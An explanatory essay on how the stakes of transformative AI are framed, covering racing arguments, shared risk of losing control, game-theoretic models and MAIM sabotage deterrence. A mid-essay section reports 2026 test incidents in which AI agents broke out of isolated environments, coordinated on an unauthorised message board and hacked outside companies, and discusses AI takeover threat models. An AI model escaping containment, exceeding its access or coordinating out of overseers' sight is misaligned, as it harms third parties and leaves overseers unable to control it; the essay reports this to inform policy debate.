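# Ways of describing the stakes of transformative AI without presenting it as a prize for the winner

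## How a warning about fast AI progress becomes a reason to race

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who expect it generally have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes superintelligence as "perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice". The paper reports that many researchers now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here.

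Superintelligence could follow soon after AGI. AI systems that do AI research would build better AI systems, which would do the research faster. The statistician I. J. Good named this loop an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The term now covers any period in which AI speeds up AI research enough to greatly increase capabilities within months or a few years, and "fast takeoff" means the same thing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that AI that can replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. One of their recommendations is to raise awareness, so that people need less time to understand the issues when they have to make decisions.

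That warning comes with advice to prepare, but a government can easily take it as advice to win because of the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage". A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces the phrase to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it meant a lead over all rivals large enough for "complete world domination". If an intelligence explosion gives that lead to whoever sets it off first, the speed of the technology becomes a reason to hurry.

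Framing a subject means choosing which of its features to stress, and that choice suggests what the problem is and what someone should do about it. Writers can present the same forecast of a year of very fast AI progress as a safety problem, a planning problem or a contest. The winner-take-all framing presents it as a contest in which the first to reach some level of AI capability gains everything and the rest lose.

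Scholars of international relations use the term "securitization" for presenting a matter as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. It works only if the audience accepts the claim, as Werner (2024) explains in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. Her example is a newspaper article in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used "we" to mean both himself and the United States. The effect of securitization depends a good deal on who "we" refers to. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, borrows a distinction from the political scientist Nathan Sears between treating a danger as a threat to the nation and treating it as a threat to humanity. Sears argues that the national framing repeatedly prevailed in the twentieth century, and that this is why governments never properly removed the existential threats of the period.

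### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the winner-take-all inference has five premises:

1. AI may soon speed up its own development.
2. Once that happens, a small lead becomes a large one.
3. A large lead gives its holder lasting dominance.
4. The leader will keep control of its own systems.
5. Others will race whatever we do.

Therefore we should race.

The fullest statement of the case comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he begins by observing that AI researchers do their work on computers. They read papers, think of experiments, run them, interpret the results and start again. An AI that could do this wouldn't need a robot body or a wet lab, and a company that had one such AI could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Aschenbrenner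 estimated that the chips he expected by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading company when he wrote.

By his estimate, better algorithms had been raising the efficiency of AI by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. If the automated researchers made that progress ten times faster, the gain in a single year would be five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, which he compares to the whole distance between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He assumes only a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in labour because experiments need computing power, which extra researchers don't supply. He also allows that the last tenth of the job might take a year or two longer to automate. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of the loop are arguably visible already in the work that coding agents do inside AI companies.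 They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production. That reply is a stronger argument against rapid change in armies and economies than against rapid change in AI research, which mostly takes place in software.

The same figures show how a short lead could grow. If efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, a rival six months behind trails by a factor of only about 1.8. At five orders of magnitude a year, the same six months is worth a factor of about 300. When progress levels off, though, a rival following the same curve closes the gap six months later, so the leader has to use the advantage while it lasts. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, makes the related point that supremacy depends on the size of the gap, and that there is no threshold at which arriving a week early brings it.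 The calculation also assumes that the rival cannot steal the leader's work. Aschenbrenner thought theft quite likely unless American companies tightened their security, and a stolen copy of the automated researcher would let China start an intelligence explosion of its own.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner supports the military premise with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence compresses a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be equally decisive, and a lead of "mere months" could be too in a rapid intelligence explosion. He thinks the leader might even be able to find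 and disable a rival's nuclear submarines and missile launchers.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the coalition's advantage was equipment its armies already had, whereas a leader in AI would have to design and build its drones and interceptors before the window closed. Aschenbrenner answers that the leader could use robot factories and also hacking, which needs no factories. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), who collected expert statements for *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe the leader making its dominance last by using its advantage, through threats or force, to shut down every other AI programme.

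They also identify the premise that people most often leave unsaid, which is that someone will be able to control the AI. Those who expect a winner and those who expect human extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. Aschenbrenner does not quite fit this division. He expects serious safety problems around the intelligence explosion, and he treats them as another reason to be ahead. A country with a two-year lead could use six months of it to make its systems safe, while a country with a two-month lead would have no time to spare. So someone can accept everything the safety researchers say about loss of control and become more eager to race.

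Aschenbrenner's last premise is that the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort, though he admits that the Chinese government might prove incompetent or stifle its own industry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who reject the conclusion, show in *Against racing to AGI* that the pro-racing position has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would most like to race alone and least like to hold back alone, and both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Racing is then the better move whatever the other side does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

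Even if we grant all five premises, the conclusion does not quite follow. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points to a further claim that advocates of racing tend not to emphasize, that the United States would be better off after the race than under any other strategy open to it. Finishing ahead of China would not guarantee this, because a country can win an arms race and still be worse off than when it started.

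### The argument in use

Aschenbrenner concludes that "the United States must win". He calls an international treaty on safety "fanciful", and his reason matters for anyone who hopes to warn governments without setting them against each other. A government that believes in superintelligence enough to fear it, he argues, will also believe that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. He thinks any treaty would therefore be unstable, because each party could gain so much by secretly racing ahead. He does want a bargain with China, in which the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits if China accepted safety rules and limits on proliferation. But he would offer it only once it was clear that the United States was going to win.

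Later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs, so the comparison implies that AGI is a single weapon, that only one side can win it, and that there is a deadline.

Rendall and colleagues, citing a New York Times report of September 2026, quote President Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else and will stay there. The slogan doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how this view developed. Under President Biden, three ideas spread through policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI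 was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate. Officials concluded that they should cut off China's supply of advanced chips. Several of Trump's advisers don't believe AGI is imminent, and David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI chief, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The White House kept the idea of a race even as belief in the forecast weakened there, which suggests that playing down the speed of AI will not by itself stop people from treating it as a prize.

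### The search for another way to put it

Academics were worried about this language before ChatGPT. Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* in late 2017, the year China announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* examines the risks of both race talk and an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. It ends by looking for alternative framings that might encourage collaboration, and it shared the best-paper award at a leading conference on AI and ethics. Slides by Ó hÉigeartaigh, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list open questions about such framings, including how to talk about an AGI race at all. The list also includes two alternatives now in circulation, a joint AGI project and a global agreement on benefits.

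Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he argues that the US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. A race needs two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds the strong version of the story almost only in the West, often among people who stand to gain from it. He says the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies, and he makes the same case in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. He attacks the fifth premise, but he does not dispute that fast progress is possible, and he calls it plausible that a leader might one day be able to hold its advantage indefinitely.

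The evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI is mixed. The Transformer article, by one of his co-authors, notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 speaks only of exploring paths towards general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power as a state-led AGI project would require. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. The government's current lack of urgency also doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, who predicted that Beijing would take the technology seriously only as it became impossible to ignore. If Beijing is still undecided, what American officials say could influence its decision. As Werner points out, speeches about winning may be meant for Congress, but Chinese leaders hear them too. If they believe that the loser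 faces permanent subjection, it makes sense for them to try to catch up or to stop the country in the lead, perhaps by moving against Taiwan, where so many of the advanced chips are made.

The most recent collection on the theme is *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an anthology by Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026) that Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy published in June. The contributors, who include the historian of war Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro, want different things. Verity Harding, who led the project, accepts that nations will compete over AI but objects to calling it an arms race, because the phrase feeds nationalism and sidelines middle powers. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, two envoys for the AI summit in Paris, would drop the language of racing entirely and aim AI policy at practical public benefits. All three worry that talk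 of a race could help bring one about. Their objections would hold even if AI advanced slowly. That widens their appeal, but it leaves open how to talk to a government about an intelligence explosion.

Five alternatives have attracted the most discussion, and they depart from the argument at different points:

- Those who stress shared risk reject premise 4. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the rapid leap that would make superintelligence decisive is also the one most likely to end in loss of control.
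- Those who stress mutual vulnerability change premise 3: rivals would sabotage or attack a leader before it could turn its lead into dominance.
- Advocates of joint development, on the model of the European physics laboratory CERN, want to make premise 5 false by having states build the technology together.
- Advocates of benefit sharing soften premise 3, so that coming second costs a country much less.
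- Those who regard AI as a normal technology reject premises 1 and 2. Critics of the race metaphor writing in Lawfare add that the supposed race has no finish line and that AI knowledge leaks.

A listener who hears the winner-take-all framing comes away knowing that events may move fast, but still sees a prize for whoever comes first.

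## Shared risk: the case that every racer can lose

People who stress shared risk reply that there may be no prize. If the builders of a superintelligence cannot control it, it harms them as well as their rivals, so building it first does not protect them. An AI system that could defeat any army and had goals of its own would be as dangerous to the country that switched it on as to its rivals.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in Time in May 2023 that the winner of an AI arms race may be the AI itself. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, a country can in principle get far enough ahead to win, which is why nobody dares to stop. She compares the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where everyone could get across by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that, although sprinting might break the ice, he can sprint more carefully than someone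 else who might try it.

Grace says that whether rushing is a mistake depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's safety work protects everyone else, whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger grows when another party speeds up, and how the others respond. Anyone who calls the situation an arms race has already assumed answers to most of these questions.

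Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that racing may not be in the companies' interest, even though they say they are racing and behave accordingly. She compares this to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. In the comparison that gives the paper its title, several cities each drag a wooden horse through their gates for fear that their enemies will get such a prize first. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents, and the fact that other cities are pulling them in is no reason to want the biggest one. Grace thinks it matters whether racing is in people's interest because they use the need to win as a reason to put others at risk and not to bother with coordination.

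### How the case for racing undermines itself

Grace leaves the size of the danger open. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that anyone who wants to race must accept that the danger is large. It grants two assumptions that the argument for racing needs. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, care most about survival and understand what superintelligence could do. Without the second, China would have no motive to race and the United States no reason to hurry.

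A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capabilities. If gains were gradual, rivals would keep up with their own projects, or see what was coming and interfere. The leap would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country cannot dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely the builder is to lose control of the system. They argue that, whatever the likelihood would otherwise be, the risk is greater if the system would give its builder a decisive advantage. First, the damage would be as bad as it could be, because a system that can overwhelm a superpower's armed forces can also overwhelm its owner's. Second, loss of control becomes more likely. The most plausible source of such an advantage is AI that improves AI. Control methods that worked on one generation may fail on a successor that is orders of magnitude more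 capable, and there would be hardly any time to invent new ones. Racing also draws people and computing power away from work on control.

The point about damage is nearly true by definition. The point about likelihood is weaker, because it assumes research on control cannot speed up along with everything else. Advocates of racing expect it can, since the same automated researchers could work on safety.

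Katzke and Futerman also think the winner could lose even if its system obeyed every order. They expect rivals to consider attacking the project, and advocates of mutual vulnerability would make the threat of such an attack a policy. Tight security would stop rivals from erasing the lead by stealing the leader's work, but it would also give them more reason to use force.

The few people in charge of a superintelligence, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. A race increases this danger because the project has to be quick and secret, leaving legislatures and the public little chance to set limits. Americans who want to race usually say that they want to protect liberal democracy from China. Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States might win the race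 and still lose its liberal democracy.

### More ways to lose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, lengthen the list. They count five catastrophic risks, where a catastrophe means at least 100 million deaths or something morally comparable:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take over.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
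- A series of rapid disruptions wears society down until it collapses.
- People hand over control little by little because those who don't would fall behind.

Only the first of these is a problem of alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their designers or users intend. A country could solve alignment completely and still face the other four. It would also face the risks more than once, because a later AGI may behave badly even if the first behaves well.

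Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer those who expect safety research to keep up, using a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, a developer has a "safety range", the level of capability it can handle safely, and a "capability frontier", the level it has reached. Much safety research consists of tests that warn when the frontier is about to leave the range. A warning is useful only if the developer can stop, and stopping is the hardest thing for a racer to do. Researchers also have half as long to study each generation of systems if development goes twice as fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that better AI gives safety researchers better subjects to study and perhaps better assistants. They doubt that it helps as much with laws, treaties and public debate, which take time however capable the AI is.

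An intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a long one, which is supposed to be a reason to race. But it also makes it more likely that nobody controls the AI systems, and a government can't dominate anyone with systems it doesn't control.

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in an AI race: a country might be overtaken, it might provoke a war, or humanity might lose control of AI. Countries faced the first two in earlier arms races, but the third is new. International relations scholars call a world with no government above states "anarchy", and a state with superintelligence might replace it with a hierarchy. If the superintelligence escapes human control, though, it will be at the top of that hierarchy. It could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's remark that the builder of a green hydroelectric scheme has nothing against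 ants, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, it is too bad for the ants. They add that the least cautious competitor may determine the outcome for everyone, so a country gains little from being careful if a careless one develops superintelligence first.

### Why it might not be a prisoner's dilemma

A government could accept all this and still race because it expects its rivals to, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. Both papers argue that the dangers turn the game into a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other is racing. The papers illustrate this with made-up scores, where a higher number means a better result for a country.

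| Result | Advocates of racing, according to *Against racing to AGI* | *Against racing to AGI*, final version | *The Manhattan Trap* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change three of the advocates' scores. They lower the score for a joint race because of the catastrophic risks. They take one point from racing alone because coming first may not bring dominance, and add two to joint restraint because cooperation has benefits of its own.

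The scores also show how much a racer needs to trust its rival to hold back. Let p be the chance that the rival does. With the scores from *The Manhattan Trap*, holding back is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that an agreement could work even if inspectors sometimes missed a violation. With the final scores from *Against racing to AGI*, the threshold is one in three.

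Neither fraction means much, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their scores matters. That order depends on how bad it is to race alone. A government that expects to keep control of its AI will give racing alone the highest score, which puts it back in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What happened in the security tests of 2026

Until 2026, the evidence that developers might lose control of their systems came mostly from theory and laboratory experiments. In July of that year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the reports that followed in August. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers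 spent six days at OpenAI. They found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part directly, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were trying to get past a common test of hacking ability.

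Other companies then found incidents of their own. Google's Gemini hacked three companies, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured. The models were also running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access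 and saw it take a series of unauthorised actions.

After the reports on OpenAI, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to solve the problem. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026), who formerly ran the job site Indeed, cites the series of incidents as a reason for the United States and China to treat AI safety as a shared priority.

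These events count against the premise that the leader will keep control of its systems. The companies involved are among the most advanced, and they lost track of what their systems were doing even though those systems were far short of superintelligence. The victims of the intrusions were outsiders. But people did regain control, and the OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test, not to take power. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software can blame most of this on poor security, although the agents' message board is hard to explain that way.

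An official could also see hundreds of agents that can break into a technology company within a week as a weapon, and may want to have it first. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner calls the attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like. The center also quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said on 8 September, almost two weeks after the main reports came out, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

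### A pathogen rather than a missile

Disease is a natural comparison for a danger that can spread between countries no matter who creates it. In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) complains that people who want the two governments to cooperate keep using the hotline that Washington and Moscow installed after the Cuban missile crisis as their model. Yang would prefer an early-warning system. A hotline suits nuclear weapons because they belong to a few states, are kept in known places and are controlled through a chain of command. Most AI risk is more scattered. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many different models, Chinese models' share of traffic grew from a small minority in February to a majority in September, and American companies are among the customers.

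Daniel Castro had made a similar comparison in China Daily in November 2025. He likened AI safety to nuclear reactor safety and pandemic surveillance, as something rivals can work on together while they compete to build better systems.

Comparing AI to an epidemic removes the prize, because nobody wins an epidemic. But AI brings profits and military power, so governments have reasons to keep it that they don't have with a disease. The comparison also fits an intelligence explosion badly, because that would probably begin in one of a few enormous data centres belonging to a well-known company, which are more like missile sites than places where an outbreak might start. Early warning would still help, but it might have to come from inside the company.

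Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, gives a Chinese version of the shared-risk framing in *Beyond the AI Race* (2026). She argues that talk of a race hides how much both countries depend on the same supply chains, researchers and open-source software. She says it also rewards speed over safety and leads each government to see the other's precautions as hostile.

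Her most distinctive worry is that one side will mistake an accident for an attack. When an AI system malfunctions, the result may look deliberate, and the systems work so fast that officials have little time to find out what happened. Two governments that distrust each other could then enter a conflict that neither wanted. She doesn't expect a grand bargain. She would separate the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities and begin with small steps such as exchanges about safety tests, joint exercises and a common vocabulary.

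Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, applies this to the Hugging Face attack, which defenders reportedly contained with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. She takes this as a sign that managing such failures requires international cooperation. She considers misuse by terrorists and criminals the most promising subject for early agreement, followed by malfunctions of advanced systems.

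A listener has to accept less to be persuaded by Xiao's case about accidents than by the American arguments. She mentions existential risk elsewhere, but this case works even for someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. For the same reason, it gives little sense of how fast AI might advance. It also suits China, because she wants no new sanctions or technology restrictions imposed just before the two governments meet. An American hawk will answer that the country behind has the most to gain when the leader slows down.

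Beijing's concern could still be genuine, according to the Center for American Progress, because the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The party probably worries more about an American laboratory rushing out a model than about Chinese laboratories, which it believes it can manage. On this view, self-interest gives both governments enough reason to reduce the risk, even if they do not trust each other.

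### If the listener doubts that AI will escape control

The main shared-risk argument depends on two claims, that AI will become enormously powerful and that its makers may be unable to control it. A minister who accepts only the first will expect an overwhelmingly powerful technology that does what it is told. That is the prize in the winner-take-all argument, so the warning will only have made the prize sound bigger to that minister.

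This is a realistic worry, because informed people disagree about control. Fearon asks how we can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though an AI that seeks power may not get it. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk was large or that there was none.

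One response is to try harder to persuade. In September 2026 the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote that sceptics and China still needed to become "properly scared" (*Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Toner would show Chinese officials frankly what American researchers have observed. This may work, but fear of AI in general can easily become fear of the other side's AI, so the choice of evidence matters. An account of a company losing control of its own agents is harder to use as an argument for racing than an account of how well the agents can hack.

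Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have the better reply, which is that rejecting one of their five risks does not mean rejecting the others. Someone who is confident that engineers will make AI obedient has more reason to ask whom it will obey. They suggest that a lower risk of AI takeover may mean a higher risk of people misusing AI. The sceptical minister could therefore dismiss the risk of rogue AI entirely and still fear a war or a coup at home.

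These other fears won't persuade everyone either. The risk of war depends largely on other governments believing in the prize, so a minister who thinks they don't will feel safe. A warning about concentrated power is unlikely to deter people who expect to hold that power. It should carry more weight with legislators, voters and allied countries, who would lose out.

### If defeat seems worse than catastrophe

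Another listener may accept the whole argument about control and still decide to race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". People who used it thought losing to the Soviet Union was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials could similarly come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

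Katzke and Futerman admit that this could be rational. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate. If the government regards extinction and Chinese dominance as equally bad, building carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20 per cent chance, so it builds. They agree with Sears that a threat to humanity is also a threat to every nation, but write that a government may still think removing that threat exposes its nation to a more likely one.

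The example relies on treating extinction and Chinese dominance as equally bad. If China also had a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, holding back would leave the United States facing a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese dominance, compared with a 10 per cent chance of extinction if it built. Holding back would be better as long as dominance was less than about 44 per cent as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton went much further when he considered whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

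Katzke and Futerman would rather lower the 20 per cent chance that China goes ahead than depend on leaders who think like Compton. If the United States could be confident that this chance was below 10 per cent, it would do better to hold back, even if it regarded defeat and extinction as equally bad. Its own actions also affect that chance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing convinces the other side that it must race too, while restraint makes this less likely and leaves room for agreements and penalties. They take no stand on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

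Much therefore depends on verification, each side's ability to check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that other countries could observe from outside, and whistleblowers and independent auditors could provide more evidence. Inspections often fail because they reveal too many military secrets, but they expect a superintelligence project to be separate enough from other uses of AI to avoid this. That looks doubtful now that the coding agents companies use in their ordinary work also help to build the next generation of AI. Better algorithms are another problem. Rendall and colleagues expect that they will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and counting data centres will then no longer be enough.

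If verification fails, a government can still make its rival's AI safer by sharing what it learns about alignment. Each state has a reason to do this, because none gains when another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might be wise to publish its research on alignment and control even if China does not. A country can share such research during a race, but doing so does not slow the race.

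## Mutual vulnerability: the case that no state would be allowed to win

A government that is sure it can control its AI still has to deal with other governments. If they expect a superintelligence to leave them at its owner's mercy, they have a strong reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. Because this danger comes from rivals, the argument can persuade a minister who dismisses warnings about rogue AI. The minister only has to believe that Beijing or Moscow expects superintelligence to give its owner that much power and is able to disrupt the project.

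Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies AI companies with training data. They call the situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

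### What each state threatens

A state that races to build superintelligence endangers its rivals if it loses control of the system, and also if it keeps control, because it can then do what it likes to them. The rivals therefore don't have to settle whether AI can be controlled before they act. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to threaten to sabotage any foreign project that looks like a bid for dominance, starting with covert interference and moving to open attacks if that fails.

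The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such projects are already vulnerable. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but would fall behind in the race because of the time and effort required.

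The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, since intelligence agencies already spy on their rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make it more stable by discussing red lines, meaning acts that would provoke a response, and by setting out increasingly severe responses. They also want states to avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like escalation, and to let one another check where chips are and what data centres are doing. They expect to rely on the threat of sabotage for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify more reliably.

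Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates the two and estimates how likely the forecast is to come true. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. The inputs are one analyst's judgements, but the result is far below what the word "assured" in MAIM's name implies.

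### How far the nuclear comparison holds

MAD depends on retaliation. Each side protects enough of its weapons to strike back after an attack, so neither gains by attacking first, and a government that receives an ambiguous warning can wait before responding. MAIM instead depends on pre-emption, so states must act before a rival has harmed them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike.

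Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say the difference answers objections from Wildeford and Delaney, who had pointed out that a victim might not know who had attacked it, and that its means of retaliation might not survive. A saboteur doesn't need to retaliate, they argue, and the fear of sabotage can deter a developer whoever the saboteur might be. But a state that relies on pre-emption can't safely wait, because it loses its chance once the rival has a superintelligence.

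A nuclear launch is also a single, unmistakable event, whereas companies automate AI research gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because each step is too small to justify an attack. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that companies can't easily keep their models from crossing the line. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if its makers didn't intend that.

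Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines needn't be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a foreign government gives up nothing by leaving the grid alone, whereas AI companies already use coding agents to build their next models. A vague threat against automated research would leave them unsure how much of their daily work they had to stop.

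Detecting a violation is harder still. Governments can see missiles coming, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that they can count planes and missiles but not AI. Rendall and colleagues think rivals are therefore likely to disagree about who is ahead, and could both enter a war expecting to win. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) identifies this lack of visibility as the central weakness of MAIM. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they don't show what the models inside it can do. Even the developers can't reliably predict that, as Abecassis says, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training. OpenAI lost track of its own agents in July 2026, and a foreign intelligence service would have to judge such systems with much less access.

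Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line unless it can tell when the rival has crossed it, and for that it needs inspections. It could threaten something else the rival values until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reasons to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary spying and add inspections later. That order is possible, though the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946.

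### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

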